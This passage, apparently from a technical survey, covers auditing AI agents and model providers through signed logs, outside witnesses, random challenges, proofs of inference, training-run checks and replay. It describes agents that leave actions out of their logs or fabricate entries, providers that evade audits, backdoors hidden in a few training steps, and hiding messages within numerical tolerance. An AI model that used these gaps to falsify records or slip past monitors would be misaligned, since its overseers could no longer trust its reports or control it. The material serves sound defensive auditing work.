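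Zhao proves that signing a log cannot reveal actions the agent left out of it. In one possible history, an agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In another, it also sends email C without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Whether she concludes that every email had approval or that one did not, she will be wrong in one of the histories. Signatures and links don't help her, because they cover the same entries in both. Zhao's proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Real agents may do both, which makes their logs even weaker evidence.

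Zhao also cites an experiment on the log that an agent's harness (the software that runs the agent) keeps about itself. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### Evidence the provider does not control

The simplest remedy is a witness, an outside party that stores the state of a log so that later deletions can be detected. If the bank sends the regulator the latest hash every evening, as it did with the top of its Merkle tree, it can't rebuild the chain in August without contradicting the hash from 14 March, nor can it cut off the end of the chain unnoticed. It can still alter the current day's receipts until it sends the evening hash, so a shorter interval leaves less time for tampering. The bank could also maintain two chains and show one to the regulator and the other to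 the auditor. To catch this, the regulator and auditor must compare the hashes they received.

A witness can also supply an independent timestamp. Someone who steals a service's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt. Sello therefore uses the time when the public log added the receipt, and rejects any receipt added after the service revoked the key.

An outside party has to observe the bank's decisions, not only store hashes, to expose one that the bank never recorded. *Hearsay* (2026) describes how to do this for agents. An agent's harness has to call the language model, so a separate process can log every request and reply. It keeps these in a hash chain outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. A program then compares this ledger with the harness's own record to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and fabricated or rewritten entries,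 which appear only in the harness's record. The comparison has to be automatic, because examiners who received the ledger along with the record did no better at answering questions about the run than examiners without it.

A second record may not be enough to show who did something. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have left one out, but a person could have sent the fourth email from the same account. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email.

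The bank's applicants can serve as a second record too, if they keep their receipts. Say 5% of them keep a receipt and would present it, and the bank doesn't know which ones. If the bank drops one refusal, it has a 5% chance of exposure. If it drops 20, and whether one applicant kept her receipt is independent of whether another did, the chance that at least one of the 20 can expose it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

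With 59 omissions, the chance of detection passes 95%. A few careful applicants therefore make large-scale omission risky, but they offer little protection against a bank that hides one embarrassing case.

The condition that the bank doesn't know who keeps receipts matters because a bank would probably omit people who seem unlikely to complain. If only 1% of those people keep their receipts, the chance of exposure after 20 omissions falls to 18%. The bank might also fail to issue receipts for the refusals it wants to hide. Applicants therefore need to know that they should receive one, for example because the law treats a refusal without a receipt as invalid.

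To use her receipt, the applicant asks the bank for an inclusion proof, the list of hashes that links her record to the top of the Merkle tree. If the bank has dropped her refusal from the tree, it can't produce this proof. Randomly sampling records from the tree would not have exposed the omission, because the sample could not include the missing record.

An inclusion proof answers only whether one particular receipt is in the log. Figuera stresses the difference between this and completeness. Suppose that an owner asks a public log for all her agent's receipts, and the log's operator returns ten out of twenty. All ten pass every check, and she has no way of knowing about the others. Figuera suggests three ways around this:

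- The operator signs a statement that the list is exhaustive, so that it can't later deny having made the claim.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it herself.
- Services submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner asks all of them.

The current version of Sello guarantees none of these. And if an agent acts without calling any service that issues receipts, the owner sees an empty log, just as if the agent had done nothing.

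### Storing the record before acting

Even an honest provider can lose a record if its computer crashes. If the bank's system sends a refusal and the power fails before it writes the receipt to disk, the bank has no record of the refusal the applicant received. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this gap. A system has to store the record before it announces the decision, or accept that some records may be lost.

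Beshane built a prototype that checks a request against a fixed rule, stores a record of the decision and returns a signed receipt. In its fast mode, it hands the record to the operating system without waiting for the disk, and the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. In its two safe modes, it returns the receipt only after the operating system reports that the record is in permanent storage.

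With four requests in progress at a time, the fast mode took a median of 0.14 milliseconds per request and handled about 27,000 a second, while the safe modes took 16 milliseconds and handled about 240. Adding workers didn't help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, each request waited about 32 milliseconds.

At 240 decisions a second, the prototype can handle about 20 million a day, which is enough for a bank. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 centimetres during the 16-millisecond delay, which may be tolerable, but the prototype also stops working if a write fails, and a car must be able to brake even when its disk is full. It should brake first and record when it can, so investigators have to expect gaps in the record at the moment of a crash.

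In Beshane's tests, the prototype discards a half-written final record after an interruption but refuses to open a log with a damaged complete record or a gap in the numbering. If a client repeats a request, perhaps because it never received the answer, the prototype returns the original decision and doesn't record a second one. It rejects a request that reuses an earlier request's identifier with different content. Reloading and sorting 100,000 records after a restart took about one second. The tests Beshane lists don't include cutting the power to a real machine, so durability still depends on the disk working as its manufacturer says.

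These results come from one computer and a simple text-matching rule rather than a learned model. Beshane acknowledges that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce the performance claimed for it. The new version can't detect an operator who restores an older copy of the entire log or shows different logs to different people. Detecting either requires an outside witness.

Beshane's argument also reveals a weakness in Figuera's proposal. To avoid delays, Figuera suggests that a service can answer the agent at once and submit the receipt to the public log in the background. If the payment company's server crashes after making a payment but before submitting the receipt, the owner will never see it. The company could largely prevent this by saving the signed receipt to its own disk before it pays.

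### Valid receipts for false claims

A signature shows who asserted something, but not that it is true or that the decision behind it was sound. If a credit agency wrongly reports that the applicant missed two payments, the bank can issue a valid receipt for a refusal she didn't deserve. A logged click on "confirm" doesn't show that the person read the email. The outside ledger in *Hearsay* has the same limit, because much of it is the agent's own words, and an entry shows only that the agent produced them.

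Receipts can help catch certain false statements. Basu tested NabaOS, which compares a model's claims with the receipts, on 1,800 artificial agent responses in four languages. Two thirds of the responses contained a planted error, such as an invented tool call, a wrong count or a claim that a search had found nothing. Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best other method, a classifier based on features of the response, caught 68%.

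These figures seem slightly inconsistent. The benchmark has 200 cases of each of six types of error, so the detection rates for the six types should average 91%, but they average 87%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200 either. For invented tool calls, Basu gives 94.2%, which would be 188.4 cases. It is also odd that NabaOS missed any of these, since Basu calls the check deterministic. There may be an innocent explanation, such as averaging over several runs, but it seems safest to treat the results as a rough indication that checking against receipts works better than checking the text alone. NabaOS also can't catch errors in a tool's own output, since a wrong answer still gets a valid receipt.

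Another type of error arises when every piece of evidence is genuine but the pieces don't belong together. Say an agent tells a loan officer that the applicant missed two payments, and cites her credit report. The cited passage may be real and the agent's log may be intact, but the passage could come from an outdated version of the report, or the log from a different run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt that ties four things together with one hash:

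- the exact words of the claim and their position in the agent's output
- the passage that the agent cites
- the sequence of steps that led to the claim
- the version of the source at the time

They then made 1,280 swaps, such as attaching a receipt to another claim or another run, and their check caught 1,275 of them. When they moved a receipt to a different claim, a system with citations and a separate log caught only 18% of the swaps. Giving the citation and the log a shared run number raised this to 23%, and using the receipt's joint hash raised it to 99%. The check takes about half a millisecond per run.

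But the same team's tests show that passing such a check is weak evidence that a claim is true. They damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, for example by altering a quotation or reordering the steps, and the check rejected all 144. When they instead replaced the claims with misleading ones worded similarly to the source, the system accepted all 16. It treats a source as supporting a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the source, so "the applicant missed two payments" would support "the applicant missed no payments".

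A stricter test looks for conflicting numbers, names and negations. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that human annotators had judged, it accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the simple test. On types of wording that the researchers had kept out of its tuning, it accepted 9%. A support check can be useful, but it makes mistakes, so an auditor should report its verdict separately from the validity of the receipt. Both checks also depend on the software that logs the agent's steps recording them accurately, because the joint hash protects false entries from later changes just as it protects true ones.

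### From training to audit

A receipt can't show that a refusal was sound, but it can establish what a later audit has to examine. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) used receipts this way before most of the work on agents. Its system, Arc, is for cases where the data and the model must stay secret, such as when several banks train a credit model together without showing each other their customers' data. Arc relies on secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read in full.

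Arc builds up a receipt in stages:

1. During training, each bank commits to its data. The computers that train the model commit to the result, and they and the banks sign the commitments.
2. When an applicant gets a decision, the system adds commitments to her input and her result. The owner of the model signs the whole receipt, and she keeps it.
3. If she later asks for an audit, the banks and the model's owner must supply the original data and model again. The computers check each of these against the receipt and then run the audit on them, without revealing them to her.

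She could ask, for instance, which of her details most affected the decision, or whether a small change in them would have altered it. If the owner supplies a different model from the one that refused her, the check fails and the protocol identifies the owner as at fault.

The receipt is 720 bytes, regardless of the size of the model or the training data. With an earlier type of commitment, the applicant would have had to store 11 gigabytes for the largest model in the experiments. In one set-up, secure training of an image classifier took 15 hours, and the extra checks added about 4 minutes. For a single prediction, the checks took at least ten times as long as the secure prediction itself, but a loan applicant can wait the few seconds to few minutes they required. However, the largest model had 85 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current language models, and the secure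 computation was already very slow at that size.

Arc also depends on everyone keeping their data. If one of the banks has deleted its training data by September, the applicant can still prove that the bank committed to it in March, but nobody can run an audit that requires the data.

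## Random challenges against committed records

Checking one decision with Arc takes several computers seconds to minutes, so a bank that makes a million decisions a year could hardly have them all checked. But an auditor can find out whether the bank generally uses the network it declared by checking a few hundred decisions chosen at random, provided the bank could not know in advance which ones would be chosen.

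### Why the order matters

The protocol has four steps:

1. The bank commits to all its records, for example by sending the regulator the top value of a Merkle tree.
2. Someone draws a sample of record numbers that nobody could have predicted during step 1.
3. The bank opens the sampled records by a deadline, or proves something about them, such as that the declared network gives the recorded score for the recorded input.
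4. If a record fails the check, or the bank doesn't produce it, the bank pays a penalty.

The demand in step 3 is called a challenge.

Suppose the bank secretly used a network that needs less compute for 10,000 of its million decisions. If the auditor draws the sample before the bank commits, the bank can rerun just the sampled decisions on the declared network and commit to the corrected results, so every sampled record passes. The bank can do the same if it can guess the sample, for example because the auditor always takes every thousandth record.

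A less obvious mistake is to calculate the sample from the commitment alone. Although the bank can't predict a hash, it can change the random number in one record's commitment, calculate the new top value, and repeat until it likes the resulting sample. If 1% of the records are false and the sample has 299 records, about one sample in 20 contains no false record, so the bank would need about 20 attempts on average, each requiring about 20 hashes. The draw therefore has to include something that doesn't yet exist when the bank commits, such as the result of a later public lottery.

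The last two steps can fail too. If the bank can say without consequence that it has lost a record, it will say so whenever the auditor asks for a false one. And if there is no penalty for false records, the bank can correct the ones the auditor finds and keep what it gained from the rest.

The cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed this order for voting machines in 2006. A voter can't tell by looking at an encrypted ballot whether it contains her vote. In Benaloh's scheme, the machine commits to the encrypted ballot before the voter says whether she wants to cast or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine reveals the random number it used, and she can repeat the encryption on another device and compare the results. A challenged ballot is no longer secret, so it doesn't count, and she votes again. A machine rigged to change her vote must therefore do so before she says whether she will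 challenge the ballot.

### How many records to open

If a fraction $f$ of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability $1 - f$. All $k$ records in a sample are sound with probability $(1 - f)^k$, so the auditor finds at least one false record with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

For $f = 1\%$ and $k = 299$, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 95%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 samples give the same probability for a bank with a hundred million records as for one with a million. The formula treats each draw as independent, so an auditor who never draws the same record twice does very slightly better. To reach 95%, she needs 29 samples if 10% of the records are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are false.

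A clean sample supports only a limited conclusion. If all 299 records pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the million are false, which still leaves room for several thousand false ones. And her chance of finding one particular false record is only

$$\frac{299}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

To find it with 95% probability, she would have to open 950,000 records.

Uniform sampling is nearly useless for auditing rare, serious decisions. A self-driving car may make millions of harmless braking decisions for each one that injures a cyclist, and the harmless ones will fill the sample. It is better to open every record of a serious type, such as an emergency manoeuvre or the refusal of a large loan, and sample the rest. The provider must then commit to each record's type as well, because a bank could otherwise file an awkward refusal as a withdrawn application. Sampling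 the "withdrawn" applications would catch this if the bank did it often.

The people affected can also issue challenges, as voters do in Benaloh's scheme. An applicant who demands that the bank open her own record ensures that the challenge covers the decision she cares about.

### How large a penalty

Say cheating earns the bank $G$ if nobody notices, and costs it a penalty $L$, with no gain, if the auditor detects it. With a detection probability $p$, cheating doesn't pay if

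$$pL > (1 - p)G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > \frac{1 - p}{p}\,G$$

At $p = 95\%$, a penalty of about 5% of the gain is enough. If one record in a million is false and 299 are sampled, the penalty has to be more than 3,300 times the gain. A court might refuse to enforce such a penalty, and the bank might be unable to pay it. The calculation also assumes that the provider considers only money.

### Auditors who pose as customers

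With a language model sold over the internet, the customer can't easily tell whether the company runs the advertised model or a cheaper one. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed an audit for this situation:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to serve, in full numerical precision.
2. For each query, the server runs the model as usual and records the logits, the raw scores it gives to the candidates for each next token (a word or piece of a word). It returns a commitment to these logits along with the answer.
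3. The auditor sends queries like any other customer. Once she has an answer and its commitment, she reveals who she is and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model on the same query, forces it to follow the tokens already chosen, and measures how far its scores are from the recorded ones. It proves that it did this correctly and gives the auditor only the distribution of the distances.
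5. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

She can't demand identical scores, because rounding makes them differ slightly even when the server is honest, but they differ more when it is dishonest. For LLaMA3-70B, Guo and colleagues measured the distance between the two runs' token probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the server was honest. This rose to 1.7% when the server stored its numbers in 8 bits instead of the declared 16, and to 11% when it used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

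They then set the threshold for a flag very high, to avoid false accusations. The ranges below cover three sets of questions.

| Declared model | Cheat | Share of dishonest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 8-bit numbers | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B instead | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8-bit numbers | 1.3% to 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B instead | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8-bit numbers | 2.0% to 5.0% |
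| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8-bit numbers | 3.0% to 10.3% |

Repeated audits can make up for a detection rate as low as 1.3%. If the server cheats on a fraction $f$ of queries and the check catches a fraction $d$ of the dishonest answers, the probability of catching it at least once in $k$ audits is $1 - (1 - fd)^k$. With $f = 10\%$ and $d = 1\%$, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detection. For an outright swap of models, with $d = 42\%$ and the same $f$, 70 audits are enough.

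The 95% figure applies only if one flag is enough to reject the provider. In practice, Guo and colleagues allow three flags in a day's 3,000 audits, because an honest server might raise some by chance, and reject the server at the fourth. The chance of catching the same cheat is then only about 35% in a day, but about 99% over ten days. Under this rule, an honest server's estimated chance of rejection is below one in ten million. None of the few thousand honest answers in the experiments raised a flag, so the false-alarm rate had to be estimated by extrapolating from the shape of the distribution.

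An honest provider loses only 0.3% to 1% of its throughput while serving ordinary customers, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer. For a company that answers a billion queries a day, 3,000 proofs would add less than 0.3% to the day's machine time. For one that answers a million, they would take 1.2 to 2.7 times as much machine time as the whole service, so a small provider would need proofs that take less computation, or less frequent audits. The paper describes the audit as needing no trusted hardware, but the prototype's proofs ran inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, which is also trusted hardware. The design does avoid the need for special graphics processors.

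A bigger problem is that the scheme assumes the provider can't distinguish an auditor from a customer until she issues a challenge. After her first challenge, the provider could serve the declared model to her account and a cheaper one to everybody else. She would need a steady supply of new accounts, or real customers willing to issue challenges for her. She would also need realistic questions, because a provider could easily recognise the well-known public question sets used in the experiments. The assumption that cheating affects at least 10% of queries also excludes a provider that degrades its service for one small group.

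### Random paths through a computation

A provider can also answer a challenge without proving the whole computation, by opening small parts of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, apply the commit-then-challenge order inside a single run of a network. The provider has already published a commitment to the weights. It runs the network on the customer's input and commits to every activation, layer by layer, before the customer sends a random number that selects a path:

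1. The path starts at a random neuron in the output layer.
2. The provider opens that neuron's activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights $w_{ij}$ between them.
3. The customer checks that $a_j = \phi\left(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\right)$, where $\phi$ is the network's non-linear function.
4. The random number selects one of the neurons that feed into it, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the path reaches the input.

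For example, suppose three neurons with activations 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 feed into a fourth through weights 1, −0.4 and 2, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers as they are. The fourth neuron's activation should be 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2. If the provider committed to 0.6, the check fails.

The researchers first tried checking single neurons at random, but two different networks often behave almost the same way in their early layers, so many of these checks passed when they shouldn't have. A path always includes the late layers, where the differences are larger, and it ends at the input, which the customer knows.

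On the language model Llama-2-7B, they compared their method with zkLLM, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of the entire computation. They timed both on the same computer but took zkLLM's proof size from its paper.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the provider | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus 0.007 for each opening |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
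| Time for the customer to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The provider's work shrinks by a factor of tens of thousands, while the proof becomes about 19 times larger. A valid zkLLM proof means that every step was correct, whereas the random path offers what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness: the customer can catch a provider that ran a substantially different model and committed to that model's activations. When they compared Llama-2-7B before and after its training as a chatbot, the activations differed measurably along the sampled paths.

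A provider may escape detection by altering only one neuron. In a layer of $N$ neurons, a random path passes through that neuron with probability $1/N$. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, as in Llama-2-7B, one path would catch the change about 0.02% of the time. By the formula above, a 95% chance of catching it would take more than 12,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, these would total around 40 GB, about three times the size of the model. The researchers also tried to forge activations that pass the test. In one experiment, they searched for suitable values by gradient descent and checked about 3.5 million paths without success. They note that stronger attacks may exist, and they leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

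The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof contains some of the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to agree to that, though the method may suit openly published models running on somebody else's computers.

### Auditing a training run

So far, the commitment to the model has settled which weights the provider should use, but not how the provider produced them. If a hospital pays a cloud company to adapt a model to the hospital's data, the company might skip some of the work or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a long sequence of records and samples from it.

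The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the random seeds and every other setting that determines the training. The company trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, say every 2,000 steps. It commits to all the saved states in one Merkle tree and posts its root on a blockchain. A hash of this commitment and a later public random value then selects the intervals to check. For each interval, a committee starts from the saved state, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved state, allowing for normal rounding differences. Each saved state ends one interval and begins the next, so the company can't supply a pair of states that passes the check for one interval but doesn't match the neighbouring intervals.

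In tests on four models, the committee's check rejected every interval in which Su and colleagues had cheated by dropping a tenth of the data, reusing old updates, lowering the precision or altering the inputs. However, the check can only catch cheating in the intervals that the committee opens. A company that takes shortcuts throughout training will fail whichever interval the committee picks, but a backdoor is much harder to catch because it can be confined to a few steps. In another experiment by Su and colleagues, interfering with 100 out of 10,000 steps was enough to change a model's answer to a chosen input, and it barely affected overall accuracy (93.06% instead of 93.14% for an image classifier). If those 100 steps lie within one interval and the committee opens 5% of intervals, it will miss the backdoor 95% of the time.

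OVIG relies on a deposit to make up for this. Let $S$ be what the company saves by cheating, $V$ any private benefit it gets from an undetected cheat, $R$ its fee, $p$ the probability of detection and $e$ the probability that an honest company fails the audit by bad luck. The company does better by being honest if it stands to lose at least

$$L > \frac{S + (1 - p)V}{p - e} - R$$

For a simulated job of a million steps, the researchers calculate a deposit of about $493 if 5% of intervals are audited and about $2,436 if 1% are. Judging from their timings, the job takes around 33 hours on one graphics card and would probably cost a few tens of dollars. Even the smaller deposit is therefore many times the price of the work, yet it is too small to cover a valuable backdoor. If the backdoor is worth $1 million to the company, with $p = 5\%$ and $e = 0.5\%$, the deposit has to be about $21 million.

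Checking more intervals raises $p$, but it also gives an honest company more chances to fail, because it loses its deposit if even one interval is rejected. The allowance for rounding differences has to suit the job. When Su and colleagues set it using one dataset and applied it to another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. The committee opens 25 of the simulated job's 500 intervals, so at that rate an honest company would fail about 24% of the time. In most of their other tests the rate was close to zero, so setting the allowance separately for each dataset seems worthwhile.

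With 5% of intervals audited, the procedure adds 14.3% to the computation needed for the simulated job. Most of this efficiency comes from using long intervals. If the company saved its state at every step and the committee checked individual steps, the total computation would be over 16 times that of training alone, and the saved states would fill 90 terabytes instead of 46 gigabytes.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid storing most of these states by running the checks during training. Their system writes a signed, chained record of every update, which contains hashes of the data and the optimiser's state (the running totals that training uses to choose the next step) and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. The system computes the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random directions, which is fast enough to do at every update. A trainer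 who changes the weights between two updates will either alter the fingerprint or have to change a great many weights at once. After writing each record, the system requires a replay of that update with a probability of about 1%.

Each false update has a 1% chance of being replayed, so a single one will probably go undetected, but a trainer who makes 299 has a 95% chance of being caught. Liu and Sharma argue that a poisoning attack large enough to work would almost certainly be detected, and their tests with models of 100 million parameters support this. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. An outsider can also use the record to check whether the training data included a particular text, such as the answers to a test on which the model later did suspiciously well.

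In the practical version, a program on the trainer's own computer chooses which updates to replay. The program is obfuscated, meaning it has been scrambled to make it hard to understand or modify. A trainer who extracts the program's signing key can write any record she likes, and Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that she can't extract it. OVIG doesn't need this assumption, because the random value comes from outside and other people do the replaying, but it does need an honest majority on the committee.

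### Auditing a bill

Providers charge for language models by the token, including tokens the customer never sees, so customers have little to check their bills against. Checking is even harder when an agent makes many calls through a broker, a company that passes them on to different providers. Suppose an agent makes two calls, costing 3 cents and 8 cents. The broker could leave out the receipt for the 3-cent call, include the 8-cent receipt twice and charge 16 cents. Every receipt on the bill would have a valid signature, and the receipts would add up to the total.

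Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, prevent this by having the broker and the provider both sign a receipt whenever the provider accepts a call. Each keeps a copy and can send it directly to the auditor. The auditor requires exactly one receipt for each accepted call, which exposes the duplicate and the omission.

The provider could still inflate the token count. Proving every call in full would slow the service down, so the provider puts a commitment to the details of the computation in the receipt and postpones the proof. Once the bill is final, the auditor selects some requests at random, and the customer can also challenge her own. The provider then has to prove that the token count and charge for those requests follow from what it committed to. Proving 1% of requests takes, on average, 1% of the computation needed to prove them all.

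In a test with eight calls, postponing proofs of limited scope cut the customer's wait for the protocol from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. With signed receipts alone, throughput for five models stayed between 94% and 107% of normal. The auditor also rejected all 1,600 fraudulent requests that Du and colleagues tried with valid signatures. If a party fails to produce evidence by the deadline, the auditor records the audit as incomplete and does not accept the bill. An incomplete audit needs its own consequences, or the provider will prefer it to a failed proof. A correct bill may still include calls that nobody needed the agent to make.

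### Records the provider never committed to

Random challenges can't reveal a refusal that the bank left out of its Merkle tree. To find it, the auditor again needs a record from outside the bank.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has proposed capturing evidence with network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. If the auditor controls the tap, she gets a second list that doesn't depend on what the provider chose to record. At the bank, a tap between the scoring computer and the rest of the network would capture each application entering the computer and each score leaving it. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap can store a hash of each encrypted message, and the auditor can later demand that the bank produce and decrypt the message.

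The auditor would then draw her sample from the tap's list and ask the bank to match each message with a committed record. If the bank left out 1% of its decisions, 299 challenges would again expose at least one omission with 95% probability. If the messages carry a record number that she can read, she can compare the two lists in full and find even a single missing refusal.

A tap captures only what passes through its cable. The auditor has to know that there is no second line, which probably means inspecting the building, and that nobody has tampered with the tap since she installed it. The tap also misses work done entirely inside one computer, because that work produces no traffic. Self-driving cars are especially awkward because they make braking decisions on board, so a tap would have to sit on the wiring between the car's sensors, computer and brakes.

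## Recomputing a model's output to check it

After drawing one of the bank's committed records, an auditor still has to check whether the declared model produces the recorded score. The most direct way is replay, in which she runs the model again on the recorded input and compares the two scores.

### What the auditor needs

To replay the bank's refusal, the auditor needs the 200 input values, the weights from March and the program that ran them. To replay a language model's output, the auditor also needs the sampling settings and the seed, because a sampling procedure picks each token partly at random. The model gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, and the procedure uses these scores to pick one. Its settings include the temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and filters that rule out the least likely ones. The seed is the number from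 which the computer derives its random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices.

Customers rarely have everything they need to recompute a model's output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes a provider can make without the customer seeing them, such as storing the weights less precisely, skipping some of the network's layers, or returning a cached answer to a similar earlier question. Many providers also don't let customers set the seed. A provider that chooses the seed can try many and keep the answer it likes best, so the auditor should choose the seed, or at least fix it beforehand.

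Getting the weights is usually the biggest obstacle. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama, but a company that sells access to a secret model won't give customers its weights. The company can use replay to check its own servers, and it could let an auditor run the model on its premises. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers rerun parts of the computation inside trusted hardware, which would keep the weights hidden from them.

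### Why the same model gives different numbers

Even an auditor who has everything on this list may get a different answer from an honest provider. Computers store most of a network's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

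$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;\to\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

Graphics processors split a long sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. Different chips and software versions split the sum differently, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that many details of the rounding and the order of addition on NVIDIA's chips are unspecified.

The split can also change from one minute to the next on the same machine. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason the same question gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

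A tiny difference in the logits usually changes nothing, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are nearly tied. The model then continues from a different text, so every later token may change too. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

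The most common of the 80 answers came up only 78 times, so two runs by an honest provider would produce the same text less than 8% of the time. An auditor who demanded identical text would reject an honest provider more than 92% of the time on this question.

The auditor can keep one changed token from affecting the rest by giving the model the prompt and the provider's whole answer instead of having it write a new one. At each position, she checks which token the model would have picked next, given the provider's text up to that point. This is also faster than writing a new answer, because the model can process all the positions at once. But the small differences in the logits remain, so she has to either remove their cause or allow for them.

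### Making replay exact

Thinking Machines removed the cause by rewriting the programs that do the arithmetic, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new programs took 42 seconds instead of 26, though Thinking Machines had made little effort to speed them up. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on the same principle. If every honest run gives the same bits, anyone can settle a dispute by running the model again and comparing the results.

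Whole numbers avoid the rounding problem because their sum is the same in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses them to make a model's results exactly repeatable. The paper claims only that honest runs agree. To catch a dishonest server, an auditor would also need a rule for choosing what to recompute and a commitment to the intermediate values.

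The provider may not have to change its software at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on NVIDIA chips with two widely used programs and got identical bits each time, provided that the following stayed fixed:

- the type of chip
- the versions of the software
- the number format and the routines that handle it
- the number of chips sharing the work within each layer
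- the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider would have to record one extra whole number per step. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so the auditor wouldn't need to see other customers' prompts. This may not hold on every server, because some models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and other customers' tokens can affect which parts have room.

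In the one exception Cankaya found, repeated runs differ even under identical conditions because some routines for compressed models add partial results in whatever order they finish. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B differed with one routine for compressed models but not with another.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the exact bits produced by four types of NVIDIA chip. Most tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered the whole model. An auditor may therefore not need the provider's hardware, though she would need a detailed description of it.

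Requiring an exact match also makes cheating harder. If the auditor tolerates small differences, a provider could use them to hide messages in the output or to conceal extra work on the same machine. But real services mix several types of chip and software, and few record all of these conditions, so auditors will probably need checks that tolerate some numerical noise for a while.

### Token-DiFR

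Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed such a check, called Token-DiFR. It works from the text alone:

1. The auditor and the provider use the same seed $\sigma$ and temperature $T$ for a request.
2. The provider generates the answer as usual.
3. The auditor runs the declared model over the prompt and the answer, which gives her a logit $\ell_i$ for every candidate token $i$ at each position.
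4. She uses the seed to generate the same random number $g_i$ for each candidate as the provider did, and adds it to the logit: $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$. The candidate with the highest total is her predicted token, $\hat{t}$.
5. She scores the provider's token $t^*$ by how far its total falls short of the highest one, up to a maximum $\Delta$:

$$\text{score} = \min(z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}, \; \Delta)$$

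6. She averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

Suppose the totals are 5.3 for "Queens", 5.2 for "New" and 2.1 for "Boston". If the provider returned "Queens", the score is 0. If it returned "New", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. "Boston" would score 3.2, which is much more suspicious.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using answers to 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used different chips and software, and each faulty run had one fault. For the two smaller models, the provider and the auditor agreed on about 99% of tokens when the provider was honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreement ranged from nearly 100% on the same type of chip to 95% with different software. When the provider stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, agreement was still 92% to 93%,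 because one token is often so much more probable than the others that the 4-bit copy picks it too. The auditor therefore needs many tokens to detect this fault.

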